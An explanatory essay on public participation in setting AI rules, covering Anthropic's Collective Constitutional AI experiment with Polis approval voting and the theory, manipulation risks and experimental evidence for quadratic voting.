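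The researchers started the Polis conversation with 21 statements and required participants to vote on 30 before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. (The paper gives 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) Moderators removed duplicates, gibberish, abuse and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

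Polis found two opinion groups. Group-aware consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers accepted statements in descending order of consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which produced a cut-off of 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density so that the training method would work on both. The cut-off therefore had a sensible engineering basis, but it wasn't based on how much agreement a rule should have.

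With two groups, the cut-off score of 0.723 means about 85% approval in each if both approve at the same rate. With three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90% in each. The average statement received about 139 votes. If those votes were split evenly between the two groups, a score near the cut-off would have a standard error of roughly 0.05. The cut-off was only 0.023 above the median, so chance probably decided whether some middling statements were included.

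Participants voted on roughly 14% of the possible participant-statement pairs, a level at which group-aware consensus did badly in Blair and colleagues' test. But their test was harsher because it had only 12 candidates, so a voter at that level had cast about two votes. Participants here averaged 38, which gives the software far more information for grouping them.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded the results as 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

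| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise which model's answers people preferred in direct comparisons. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of those comparisons, and the paper calls this difference only just statistically significant. Anthropic's own article about the project, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference on either measure.

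The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, a difference Anthropic's article calls "clear but small". On questions from opinion surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers suspect that its principles on impartiality made it decline more often to give an opinion.

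These results show that a developer can train a working model on publicly chosen principles without losing much performance. They are weak evidence about approval voting, because the two constitutions differed in authorship, wording and content. Testing the voting method would require another model, trained on principles the same participants chose by a different method. The team came close to collecting the data for such a test. It debated using All Our Ideas, a pairwise comparison platform, until the launch, and built a prototype.

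The researchers also did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. They trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic now thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

### Acceptable rules and neglected risks

The best defence of approval voting is that some decisions do not need a ranking. At the Oxford conference, 93% agreed that people should be told when AI helps decide their benefits, housing or health care. A government can adopt that rule without knowing whether it ranked second or fifth. The question is also close to the kind for which Brams and Fishburn's guarantees hold, since a person can find a rule either acceptable or unacceptable, with nothing in between. Small and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison for a different task, choosing between "ideas which participants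 generally agree with, but with different priorities".

A list of acceptable rules still needs priorities when the rules conflict. The public constitution includes principles to choose the "least scary" response and to be as helpful as possible. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began telling one. Participants had approved both principles, but nobody had asked them which should take priority. The researchers acknowledge that they weighted all the principles equally even though people probably care about some more than others.

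Critics also argue that approval voting favours bland options. Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, presents this tendency as an advantage in elections, because it stops a candidate whom most voters detest from winning when moderates split the vote. A risk that few people worry about differs from a detested candidate. If 15% of participants fear that software will wrongly cut off their disability benefits and nobody else selects that risk, it gets 15% approval, even though most of the others may have no objection to dealing with it.

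Group-aware consensus does not solve this. It lets a minority lower the score of statements it dislikes, but not raise the score of a statement that others are indifferent to. Even if the worried 15% formed their own group and all agreed with a statement, a 20% approval rate among everyone else would limit its score to 0.20.

The public constitution gives the critics some support. Its criteria include choosing responses that have "the most good qualities" and are "most worthwhile", which few people would oppose but which would be difficult to apply. None of its 75 principles covers the needs of marginalised communities or support for democracy, although the researchers had included a starting statement on each. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare, failed because the groups disagreed.

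But the principle on accessibility for people with disabilities was included because enough participants agreed with it, though most presumably had no disability themselves. Approval voting can therefore select a minority's concern when the majority sees its merit, even if the majority cares much less about it. It fails the minority when other people are unsure or would have to give something up to help.

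Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes the more fundamental objection that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because people vote on isolated statements without discussing them. She describes a Dutch civic group that dropped the platform after one trial because its members saw no connection between the statements they supposedly agreed on. One group's experience is weak evidence, and most of Connor's material is media coverage and the developers' public remarks. The criticism matters more when an organiser presents the top statements as a joint programme than when each is a separate rule.

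When votes fail to separate priorities, the cause is partly the statements people vote on, rather than the voting method. In the broad, agenda-setting round of the AI consultation by vTaiwan and its partners, 307 of 389 statements reached at least 70% agreement and 171 reached at least 90%. In the narrower round on local culture and universal values, only two of the 51 statements put to a group of young people reached 70%. Participants voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should obey national law even in places that disregard human rights.

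Both rounds used the same ballot, but the second set of statements made people choose between things they valued. An organiser who wants priorities from an approval vote could write statements about risks that force similar choices. For example, one could ask whether a company should delay a useful product by three months to test it for bias, and another could ask the same about fraud.

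## How quadratic voting works and how it can be manipulated

The more divisive statements in vTaiwan's consultation made people choose between things they valued. Quadratic voting puts participants under similar pressure when they vote on an ordinary list of risks, because each has a limited budget of credits.

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* recommends the method for prioritising proposals that compete for the same limited money or time. RadicalxChange is a non-profit that promotes quadratic voting and runs votes for other organisations. Because v votes cost v² credits, each extra vote on the same option costs more than the last:

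| Votes on one option | Total credits | Credits for the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Spreading credits across risks buys more votes in total. A person who divides 100 credits equally among 24 risks can cast about 49 votes, compared with ten on a single risk. Software that accepts only whole votes would allow 48 and leave four credits unspent, too few to buy a third vote on any risk.

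### Why the price is squared

Suppose a participant's concern about risk j is uⱼ and they cast vⱼ votes on it. If a vote is equally likely to matter on every risk, a sincere participant with B credits does best by maximising

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

subject to

v₁² + v₂² + … + vₘ² = B.

At the best allocation, the last credit spent on each risk must do equal good, since otherwise the participant could gain by moving a credit. A small increase in vⱼ brings a benefit of uⱼ per vote and costs 2vⱼ credits per vote. The ratio uⱼ/2vⱼ must therefore be the same for every risk, which makes the votes proportional to the concerns:

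vⱼ = √B × uⱼ / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₘ²)

The person in the approval voting example had a concern of 9 for fraud, 6 for bias, 5 for deepfakes and 3 for job losses. With 100 credits, they would cast about 7.3 votes for fraud, 4.9 for bias, 4.1 for deepfakes and 2.4 for job losses, using 53.6, 23.8, 16.6 and 6.0 credits respectively.

Under linear pricing, where every vote costs one credit, the same person should put all 100 credits on fraud, because any credit spent elsewhere would buy a vote on something they care about less. This would hold even if their concern about bias were 8.9.

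*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) compares pricing rules in which v votes cost vᵃ. If u is how strongly a person cares about the outcome, the number of votes they buy is proportional to u raised to the power 1/(a − 1), so votes are proportional to intensity only when a is 2. Someone who cares four times as much as a neighbour buys 16 times as many votes when a is 1.5, four times as many when a is 2, and twice as many when a is 3. As a approaches 1, the voter who cares most decides everything, and as a grows very large, everyone buys one vote, as in an ordinary election.

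### The efficiency argument for paid votes

Economists first became interested in this proportionality for decisions in which people buy votes with money. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a choice between two options, A and B. Suppose a person gains u dollars if A wins and loses u if B wins, with u negative for anyone who prefers B. If each extra vote raises A's chance of winning by p, then v votes are worth 2puv and cost v², so the best number to buy is v = pu.

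If p is the same for everyone, the votes add up to p times the sum of all the values, so A wins exactly when its supporters value winning more, in total, than its opponents do. Suppose 60 people would each pay $10 to have a regulator start with deepfakes, and 40 would each pay $50 to have it start with biased hiring software. The majority's values total $600 and the minority's total $2,000, so the minority wins. Economists call this outcome efficient, and the 2018 paper proves that only quadratic pricing guarantees an efficient outcome when everyone agrees on p.

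The argument also assumes that people buy votes only to change the outcome and do not coordinate. The 2014 model further assumes that each person's value is private and drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. The argument assumes that a dollar is equally important to everyone, which gives rich people more influence. Lalley and Weyl accept that using real money may be unjust when wealth is unequal.

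They also show that voters do not all have exactly the same p. Suppose most people favour A and expect to win easily. If they bought very few votes, one determined opponent could cheaply outbid them all. In equilibrium, they buy just enough votes to deter everyone except an occasional extremist, who buys enough to swing the result alone. The chance that such a person exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, and the expected loss of efficiency shrinks towards zero. This is a strong result, but it applies to a large electorate paying for votes on two options, whereas a survey on AI risks usually has more options and no payments.

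### What changes when credits are free

Replacing money with equal credits removes the advantage of wealth, but also the cost that made people reveal how much they cared. The 2018 paper handles this by assuming a long series of decisions, so that unspent credits keep their value for later votes. In a one-off survey, unspent credits are worthless, so participants have no reason to keep any.

Everyone therefore spends the whole budget, however much they care. Someone whose concerns about three risks are 9, 6 and 3 casts 8.0, 5.3 and 2.7 votes. Someone with concerns of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 casts the same ballot, so the totals reflect only how concerned people are about each risk relative to the others on the list.

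This can reverse the result of the deepfakes example. Suppose the 60 people are slightly concerned about deepfakes and not at all about hiring software, while the other 40 care intensely about hiring software and not at all about deepfakes. Everyone puts all 100 credits on one option, which gives them 10 votes each, and deepfakes win by 600 votes to 400. When there are only two options and each person cares about just one of them, quadratic voting picks the same winner as one vote per person.

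If the 60 care about both risks, with concerns of 1.1 for deepfakes and 1 for hiring software, each casts 7.4 votes on deepfakes and 6.7 on hiring software. Hiring software then wins by about 804 to 444. Voters with free credits can show that a preference is mild only when they also care about something else on the list.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, argue that the results for paid votes should carry over to fixed budgets in large groups, because each person would want to spend so little that the limit would hardly matter. But that reasoning works only if people gain something by saving credits, and in the paper's own fixed-budget model they gain nothing.

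Free credits remove one reason to abstain. When votes cost money, a person who is almost indifferent may sensibly abstain if changing the result would cost more than it is worth to them. With free credits, voting takes only a little time.

### Withholding credits from likely winners

The derivation of sincere voting assumed that a vote was equally likely to change the result on every risk. If that chance is instead pⱼ for risk j, a participant who wants to influence the outcome should cast votes in proportion to pⱼuⱼ.

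Suppose a developer will build tests for the five risks with the most votes, and a participant has a concern of 9 for fraud and 6 for bias. A sincere ballot gives fraud 8.3 votes and bias 5.5. But if the participant is fairly sure that fraud will make the top five, they may judge a vote for it only a tenth as likely to matter as a vote for bias. Their best ballot then gives fraud 1.5 votes and bias 9.9. Someone reading this ballot would conclude that bias worried the participant more than six times as much as fraud. If many people reason this way, fraud could miss the top five.

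When only one option can win, a voter may also gain by not voting for their favourite. Someone who cares most about AI-assisted weapons, but thinks only fraud or privacy can win, would do better to spend their credits on those two. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting can reward this kind of tactic whether or not voters have a fixed budget.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, identifies a related bias when votes are bought with money and nobody knows how the population leans. People treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's, so supporters of the less popular side expect a closer contest and buy more votes. In his examples, quadratic voting never loses more than 5% of the possible benefit because of this bias, and ordinary voting usually does worse. These figures rest on a conjecture he is roughly 75% confident in, and they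 do not cover free credits.

### False accounts and vote trading

One person who spends 100 credits on a single option gets ten votes. If they can divide those credits among four false accounts, each account spends 25 credits and casts five votes, which makes 20. In general, k accounts multiply the votes by √k:

k × √(100/k) = 10√k

Splitting credits among several accounts is a particular problem when people hold credits in proportion to their money or tokens. Under linear pricing, splitting them would gain nothing. In a survey that gives every new account its own 100 credits, four accounts cast 40 votes, four times as many as one. Four accounts would also cast four times as many votes as one in ordinary voting.

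Vote trading gives real people a similar advantage. Suppose Ana cares only about fraud and Ben only about bias, and each has 100 credits. Voting alone, each casts ten votes on their favourite. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two risks, each casts √50, or about 7.07, votes on each risk. Each risk then gets about 14.1 votes instead of ten, an increase by a factor of √2. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pair can gain no more than this from an even deal. Four people with four different favourites could give each favourite 20 votes by splitting their credits evenly among all four.

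The partners do not need opposite priorities. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, one voter casts 6, 5 and −4 votes on three options and another casts 10, 1 and −1, where a minus sign means votes against. These ballots cost 77 and 102 credits. If the first voter switches to 7, 4 and −3 and the second to 9, 2 and −2, each option's total stays the same but the costs fall to 74 and 89. They can spend the saved credits on more votes.

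Voters can save many more credits when they would otherwise vote against each other. Five voters who cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 on one option spend 157 credits for a net total of 3. They could reach the same total with 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, which uses five credits and leaves 152 for other options. Allowing only positive votes prevents this, but not the trade between Ana and Ben.

In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson names collusion as his main worry about the method. Weyl estimates that three to seven well-chosen people could distort a paid vote on the scale of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage if nobody expected them to collude. It would take about a thousand if other voters knew of the threat and bought more votes in response. Survey participants with a fixed budget can respond that way only by taking credits from other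 risks.

Traders also have a reason to cheat. If Ben keeps his promise but Ana secretly puts all her credits on fraud, fraud gets 17.1 votes instead of 14.1, and bias gets 7.1. This temptation probably prevents many deals among strangers in a one-off survey, but organisations that meet every month have more to lose by breaking a promise. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend changing the voters from one round to the next.

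### Optimism's change of rules

Optimism is a blockchain network whose community rewards projects for work they have already done. Selected voters, called badgeholders, divide tokens among the projects, and a formula turns their ballots into shares of the fund. The first four funding rounds distributed more than $100 million, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025).

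The first round used a quadratic rule, under which each project's share was proportional to the sum of the square roots of the tokens it received from each voter. The second round used the mean, so each project's share was proportional to the total number of tokens it received. The third and fourth rounds used versions of the median and set minimum requirements for funding. The fourth also capped what one project could receive.

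Briman and colleagues measure how hard it is to attack such rules through bribery and control. The cost of bribery is the number of tokens that voters must move to raise a project's share by a given amount. The cost of control is the number of voters an attacker must add or remove.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose 100 voters each divide 100 tokens equally among four projects, and an attacker wants money for a fifth. The attacker either bribes 40 of them to move one token each, or adds 40 new voters who give the fifth project everything:

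| Rule | Share after bribing 40 voters | Share after adding 40 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Mean | 0.4% | 28.6% |
| Median, counting zeros | 0% | 0% |

The quadratic rule is more vulnerable than the mean to small bribes to many people, because the first token a voter gives to a project has the largest effect. It is less vulnerable to newcomers who support a single project, because voters who put all their tokens on one project cast fewer votes in total.

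The median resists both attacks here because most voters still give the fifth project nothing. But it can change abruptly when opinion is evenly divided. Yu and colleagues give the example of a project that receives 100 tokens from each of four voters and none from another four. Its mean and median are both 50. If a ninth voter gives it nothing, the mean falls to 44.4 and the median to zero.

Yu and colleagues also simulated attacks with 133 voters and 374 projects, and scored how far each attack changed the distribution of funds. When projects colluded, the quadratic rule scored about 0.25, while the mean and median rules scored above 9,000. These scores come from attacks of very different sizes, so they are not a fair basis for the paper's conclusion that quadratic voting is by far the most resistant of the three. With 374 projects of similar size, a score of 9,200 means that one project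 gained about 50 percentage points of the funds, or that two gained about 35 each. Under the mean rule, colluders could do that only by controlling at least half of all the tokens. The simulated attack on the quadratic rule was far smaller. The model also assumed that nobody could open false accounts.

Briman and colleagues show that voters can gain by misreporting under all four of Optimism's rules. In their quadratic example, three voters want the first of two projects to get 70%, 40% and 30% of the money. If they report those figures, the project gets 48.3%. The first voter can raise this to 50.2% by reporting 80%.

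Part of the problem is that voters may misunderstand what the numbers mean. Taking square roots brings the shares on a ballot closer together, so even a lone voter who entered 70% and 30% would get a result of roughly 60% and 40%. To get a 70/30 split, the voter would have to enter about 84% and 16%. A survey with credits could cause the same confusion unless it shows participants their votes as well as the credits they spend.

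In simulations based on ballots from the fourth round, Briman and colleagues found that a more complicated rule, the majoritarian phantom rule, was the hardest to manipulate through bribery or control. It adds artificial votes before taking each project's median and adjusts those votes until the shares add up to the whole budget. However, the quadratic and mean rules came closer to the shared opinion that the researchers had built into their artificial ballots, so an organiser who expects honest answers might reasonably prefer one of those two.

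### Secrecy and the Colorado ruling

A secret ballot makes vote trading harder because neither partner can check that the other kept the bargain. Georgescu and colleagues consider it the main defence, provided that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. But when the voters are public officials, secrecy conflicts with accountability.

Democrats in Colorado's legislature began using quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which spending bills to prioritise. A conservative non-profit, the Public Trust Institute, sued the Democratic leaders, arguing that the practice broke the state's open meetings law (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Denver District Court's ruling, *Order re* (2024), explains that RadicalxChange emailed each legislator personal links to an online ballot, then sent the legislature the totals and destroyed the individual score sheets.

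The leaders argued that the exercise was not a meeting because legislators filled in their ballots alone, and that every bill still had to go through public hearings and votes. Judge David Goldberg disagreed, ruling that setting priorities was part of making policy and that sending votes through a third party amounted to a series of private communications about public business. He also found that the procedure broke the ban on secret ballots. Roberts's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law* reports that Goldberg thought the public had a right to know about the "trading relationships" that a legislator's priorities could reveal.

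The judge called quadratic voting a useful tool and let the legislature keep using it if the votes were public. But public votes would let legislators check whether their trading partners had kept their promises. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), the state later changed its open meetings law for legislators through a bill sponsored by two of the defendants, so the ruling may not describe the current rules.

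Members of the public surveyed about AI risks have no constituents, and an organiser can keep their ballots secret. An organisation that votes on behalf of its members is closer to the Colorado case, since its members may reasonably ask how it spent its credits.

### Identity checks and discounts for coordination

Checking identities is the most direct way to prevent false accounts. An organiser can recruit a panel and send each person a link that works once, instead of opening the ballot to anyone with an email address. This does not prevent trades between real people, but such trades are hard to arrange in a random sample because its members rarely know one another.

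Another approach is to give less weight to support from people who are connected. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) presents a version developed for Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods. Gitcoin had used quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Four donations of $25 produce a total of (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400. The donors gave $100 of that, so the subsidy is $300 before Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit its budget.

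The revised formula sorts donors into groups and calculates a subsidy for each pair of groups. A pair adds to a project's subsidy only if each group includes a donor to the project who is not also in the other group. If the four donors all belong to one group and no other, the project gets no subsidy. If two belong only to one group and two only to another, it gets $100. If each donor forms a separate group, it gets the original $300.

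After the new formula was introduced, Gitcoin used it in 32 of 38 funding rounds, either alone or blended with the old one. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and all eight thought the new formula distributed money better. Six had complained that the old formula tended to favour the most popular projects. But half worried that the new one gave people less reason to take part.

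A survey could adapt the idea by adding up the credits each group spends on a risk before taking the square root. Four false accounts spending 25 credits each would then cast 10 votes together instead of 20, which removes the advantage. But four honest people in the same group, spending 100 credits each, would cast 20 votes together instead of 40.

The organiser must also decide which voters to group together. Gitcoin grouped donors by the projects they supported, and one of the managers objected that this penalised people who had independently reached the same conclusion. On a ballot about AI risks, security researchers might all rank cyberattacks first because they have seen the same evidence, and a formula that groups people by their votes would treat them as a coordinated bloc.

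## What experiments show about quadratic voting

The case for quadratic voting assumes that people spend their credits in proportion to their concerns. Experiments can test whether they do, and whether an organiser learns more from the votes than from a simpler survey. Most of these experiments compare quadratic voting with a Likert scale, on which a person picks one of several levels of agreement, such as seven ranging from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor".

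### How people spend 100 credits

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, surveyed registered US voters in February 2016 about ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a higher minimum wage and a near-total ban on abortion. They randomly assigned people to one of three surveys. One group rated the policies on an agreement scale (1,095 people finished), another had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies (1,048), and a third used the scale and then the credits (1,055).

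In the group that used both methods, 13.1% of people chose an end of the scale on at least eight of the ten policies. With credits, 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight. The researchers counted three or more votes as a strong opinion because about the same share of answers met that threshold as fell at the ends of the scale. The threshold is low, since a person with 100 credits can cast three votes on every policy for 90 credits.

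People spent an average of 132 seconds voting with credits, compared with 102 without them. They also made an average of five revisions instead of one, sometimes changing the same answer more than once. Quarfoot and colleagues see this as evidence of more careful thought. But some of the revisions were probably just people allocating their credits, because the software counted a revision whenever someone paused for two seconds and then added another vote to the same policy. About 3.5 of the five revisions made a vote stronger, which is what one would expect if people were using up spare credits.

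Spare credits also seem to have distorted the results. Fewer people than expected gave a policy zero votes, and the researchers suspect that some spent their last credits on policies they had no opinion about. On a ballot about AI risks, the same habit would give obscure risks a few votes from people who are not worried about them.

As a test of whether votes predicted behaviour, respondents ticked the issues they wanted more information about so that they could take action. They asked for it on 42.3% of the policies they supported most strongly on the scale, and on 42.8% of those for which they cast three or more votes. The two methods were about equally good at picking out strong supporters as a group. Credits also divided this group further, since people who cast exactly three votes were less likely to ask for information than those who cast four, five or more. Ticking a box takes little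 effort, so this is a weak test of how much someone cares.

### Predicting donations and letters

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten looked at actions that take money or effort. In October 2018, they randomly assigned 3,551 US citizens from a representative panel to one of three surveys about ten policies. The first used an agreement scale. The second added a question about how important each issue was to the respondent personally, and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The third gave people 100 credits.

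Participants then decided how much of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, they would give to one of four groups that campaigned for or against gun control or immigration. The researchers later learned that they could not use their funds for political donations and paid the winners in full, but participants did not know this when they chose. Four months later, 1,569 people answered a second survey. They could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers measured how much they wrote. They could also change a gift to another participant after learning that that person had backed immigration but opposed gun control.

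For each method, the researchers estimated how much behaviour changed between the lowest possible answer and the highest, in standard deviations of that behaviour. The table shows how much larger this difference was than with the agreement scale alone, with standard errors in brackets:

| Behaviour | Gain from credits | Gain from importance question |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
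| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Change to gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Change to gift, as a proportion | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

The gain of 0.59 for gun control amounts to about $20. Credits did well on most tasks but barely better than the scale on the minimum wage. The paper's text, however, describes their effects as at least twice as large as the scale's on all four outcomes in the second survey.

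The importance question also helped, by about two standard errors on the gun donations, the immigration donations and the abortion letter. Credits did clearly better than the importance question on gun donations, by 0.38 with a standard error of 0.14. They did better on immigration donations by only about one standard error, and the researchers could not tell the two methods apart across the second survey's outcomes. An organiser who cannot use credits could therefore get some of the benefit by adding one question per risk.

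These gains do not necessarily mean that the answers were more accurate. If everyone's answers moved halfway towards the middle of a scale, the estimated difference in behaviour between the two ends would double, but the answers would predict behaviour no better. Something like this may have contributed here, because few people cast close to the maximum number of votes. Judging by the standard errors for donations, the estimates from credits were nearly twice as uncertain as those from the scale. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise grew along with the signal, so their ratio stayed roughly stable.

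Credits also revealed who had a personal stake in a policy better than the agreement scale did. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men on the agreement scale, so the answers did little to identify who would benefit. With credits, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes for equal pay. People planning to have children, or who had just had one, also tended to cast more votes for paid parental leave. Credits may therefore help show whether a risk worries the people it would harm most, such as applicants turned down by biased hiring software.

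The credit survey provided more information, but about 6% of people dropped out of it, compared with 1% for the other surveys. Participants also had to watch a 90-second video explaining the method. In the earlier field survey, people rated their experience with credits at 7.9 out of 10 and with the scale at 8.5.

### What the budget and the squared price contribute

Quadratic voting differs from an agreement scale in two ways. People have a limited budget of credits, and each further vote on the same option takes more credits than the last. A good result for quadratic voting could come from the budget alone, in which case a simpler ballot with one credit per vote would be enough.

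*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. One asked which social causes deserved more support, and the other asked which aspects of watching a video mattered most. As a check on their answers, participants entered a lottery for $35 and decided how much of any winnings they would donate to each option. Their quadratic votes matched these decisions better than ratings on an agreement scale did, and the paper describes the effect as medium to high when people had enough credits.

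Medium and large budgets gave a closer match than small ones. One likely reason is that a small budget limits how precisely people can express their priorities. Someone with nine credits for nine causes can cast one vote on each or three on a single cause, with few options in between. In the two political surveys, people had ten credits per policy. At that ratio, a list of 24 AI risks would require 240 credits.

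A third experiment tested the budget and the squared prices separately. In preliminary results, neither a budget with one credit per vote nor squared prices without a budget did significantly better than the agreement scale. Crowd Dynamics Lab concludes that both parts are necessary. That is plausible, since a sincere voter paying one credit per vote should put everything on a single option, but the evidence is weak. A nonsignificant result may still reflect a real benefit, and only a direct comparison could show that quadratic prices work better than a constant price. Cavaillé and colleagues leave open which part accounts for most of the effect in their survey.

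The donation test may also favour credits, because dividing $35 among several causes is more like spending a budget of credits than giving separate ratings. A developer dividing staff time among safety tests faces a similar choice, so the result is more relevant to that decision than to predicting how people would vote or protest.

### Whether quadratic voting changes the outcome

Measuring intensity matters most to a decision-maker if it can change the result. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested whether it can, using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. The researchers recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk and, after removing unusable responses, had 313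 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting and 306 who used another method, storable votes.

On the simplified ballot, participants chose one of four options instead of spending credits: four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or a single vote with a weight of 2. These weights are close to those under quadratic voting when a person divides four credits equally among four, three, two or one propositions (1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2). Participants had already divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. To make the votes matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposition that passed.

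All four propositions had the same outcome under quadratic voting as under majority voting. The outcome of the immigration measure came closest to changing. It failed by 136 to 130 when each person had one vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

One result from one group is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere, so the researchers simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing people at random from their sample. A minority won at least one proposition in 30% of the simulations, averaged over four assumptions about how people use their votes. The researchers then used the importance points to score the outcomes on a scale where 0% was no better than tossing a coin for each proposition and 100% meant that the side with more points always won. Quadratic voting scored 98% and majority voting 94%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 31% of the simulations where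 a minority won at least one proposition, quadratic voting produced a worse outcome than majority voting.

Participants also concentrated their votes more than the theory recommends. About 40% chose the single heaviest vote, although their importance points implied that only 24% should have. If people did the same in a survey of AI risks, the results would exaggerate the lead of risks that many people rank first and understate support for those they rank second or third.

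Storable votes are a simpler system in which each person casts one ordinary vote on every proposition and adds one bonus vote to any of them. When Casella and Sanchez combined their two samples and simulated how people would vote, storable votes scored 94%, compared with 97% for quadratic voting and 89% for majority voting. In another version of the study, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2018), Casella and Sanchez ask whether small gains justify replacing majority voting with a less transparent system that voters may trust less. An organiser could adapt storable votes to AI risks by letting people approve as many risks as they like and mark one for extra weight.

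Decision-makers may also ignore the additional information. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, ran a pilot in Gabba Ward in Brisbane, Australia. They surveyed residents about local policies using either credits or an agreement scale and sent summaries to city councillors, expecting those who received the credit results to follow public opinion more closely. Councillors' votes tended to follow residents' preferences almost equally strongly with both methods, with slopes of 0.74 for credits and 0.71 for the scale.

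This pilot was too small to rule out a useful effect. Brisbane had 27 councillors, and the check that the two groups were comparable covered only 25 observations. The paper describes the random assignment as by individual resident in one place and by suburb in another. Bassetti and colleagues call the results exploratory, but also describe them as encouraging evidence that credits do not harm the quality of decisions, which a study this small cannot establish.

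### Mental effort and interface design

Quadratic voting requires people to keep track of credits as well as preferences. Reducing a risk from five votes to four frees nine credits, enough for three votes on a risk that has none. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (Wellings et al., 2023) compared screen designs using cumulative voting, in which each point counts as one vote, and suggested that the findings extend to quadratic voting with some additional explanation. But moving a point between options in cumulative voting leaves the total number of votes unchanged, so the experiment did not test much of what makes quadratic voting difficult.

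Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, tested a design for quadratic surveys that is meant to let people think about the options before they commit to votes (Crowd Dynamics Lab, *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think*, 2025). Participants first see the options one at a time and sort each into a "lean positive", "lean neutral" or "lean negative" group, or skip it for later. They then vote on a list arranged by group, and can still drag options to new positions.

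In a laboratory experiment, 41 participants voted on 6 or 24 public causes using either this design or a plain text list. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option and moved shorter distances through the list between changes to their votes. They made about as many changes as the others, so they did not seem to put in less effort. In interviews, they described thinking more about what they wanted and less about how to operate the ballot. With 24 options, they also tended to consider the broader effects of their choices.

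These findings suggest that sorting first changes what people focus their effort on, but each of the four conditions had only about ten people. The extra time could also mean that the screen was harder to use, though the interviews suggest deeper thought. The study did not test whether sorting brought votes closer to what people would do with their own money. Evidence of that would be a better reason to adopt sorting.

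Long lists are a practical problem because organisers already use them. Cheng and colleagues note that Colorado's legislators considered 107 bills on one quadratic ballot in 2019, and a Taiwanese government competition had 136 proposals. A list of 24 AI risks is shorter, but it is as long as the longest list in the laboratory study, and the risks would be less familiar than causes such as wildlife conservation.

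### Inclusive.AI

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) applied quadratic voting to the question of how an AI model should behave. They recruited 114 US adults who used generative AI. On a platform called Inclusive.AI, participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, and voted on how to improve such interpretations. The options were to keep the model as it was, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

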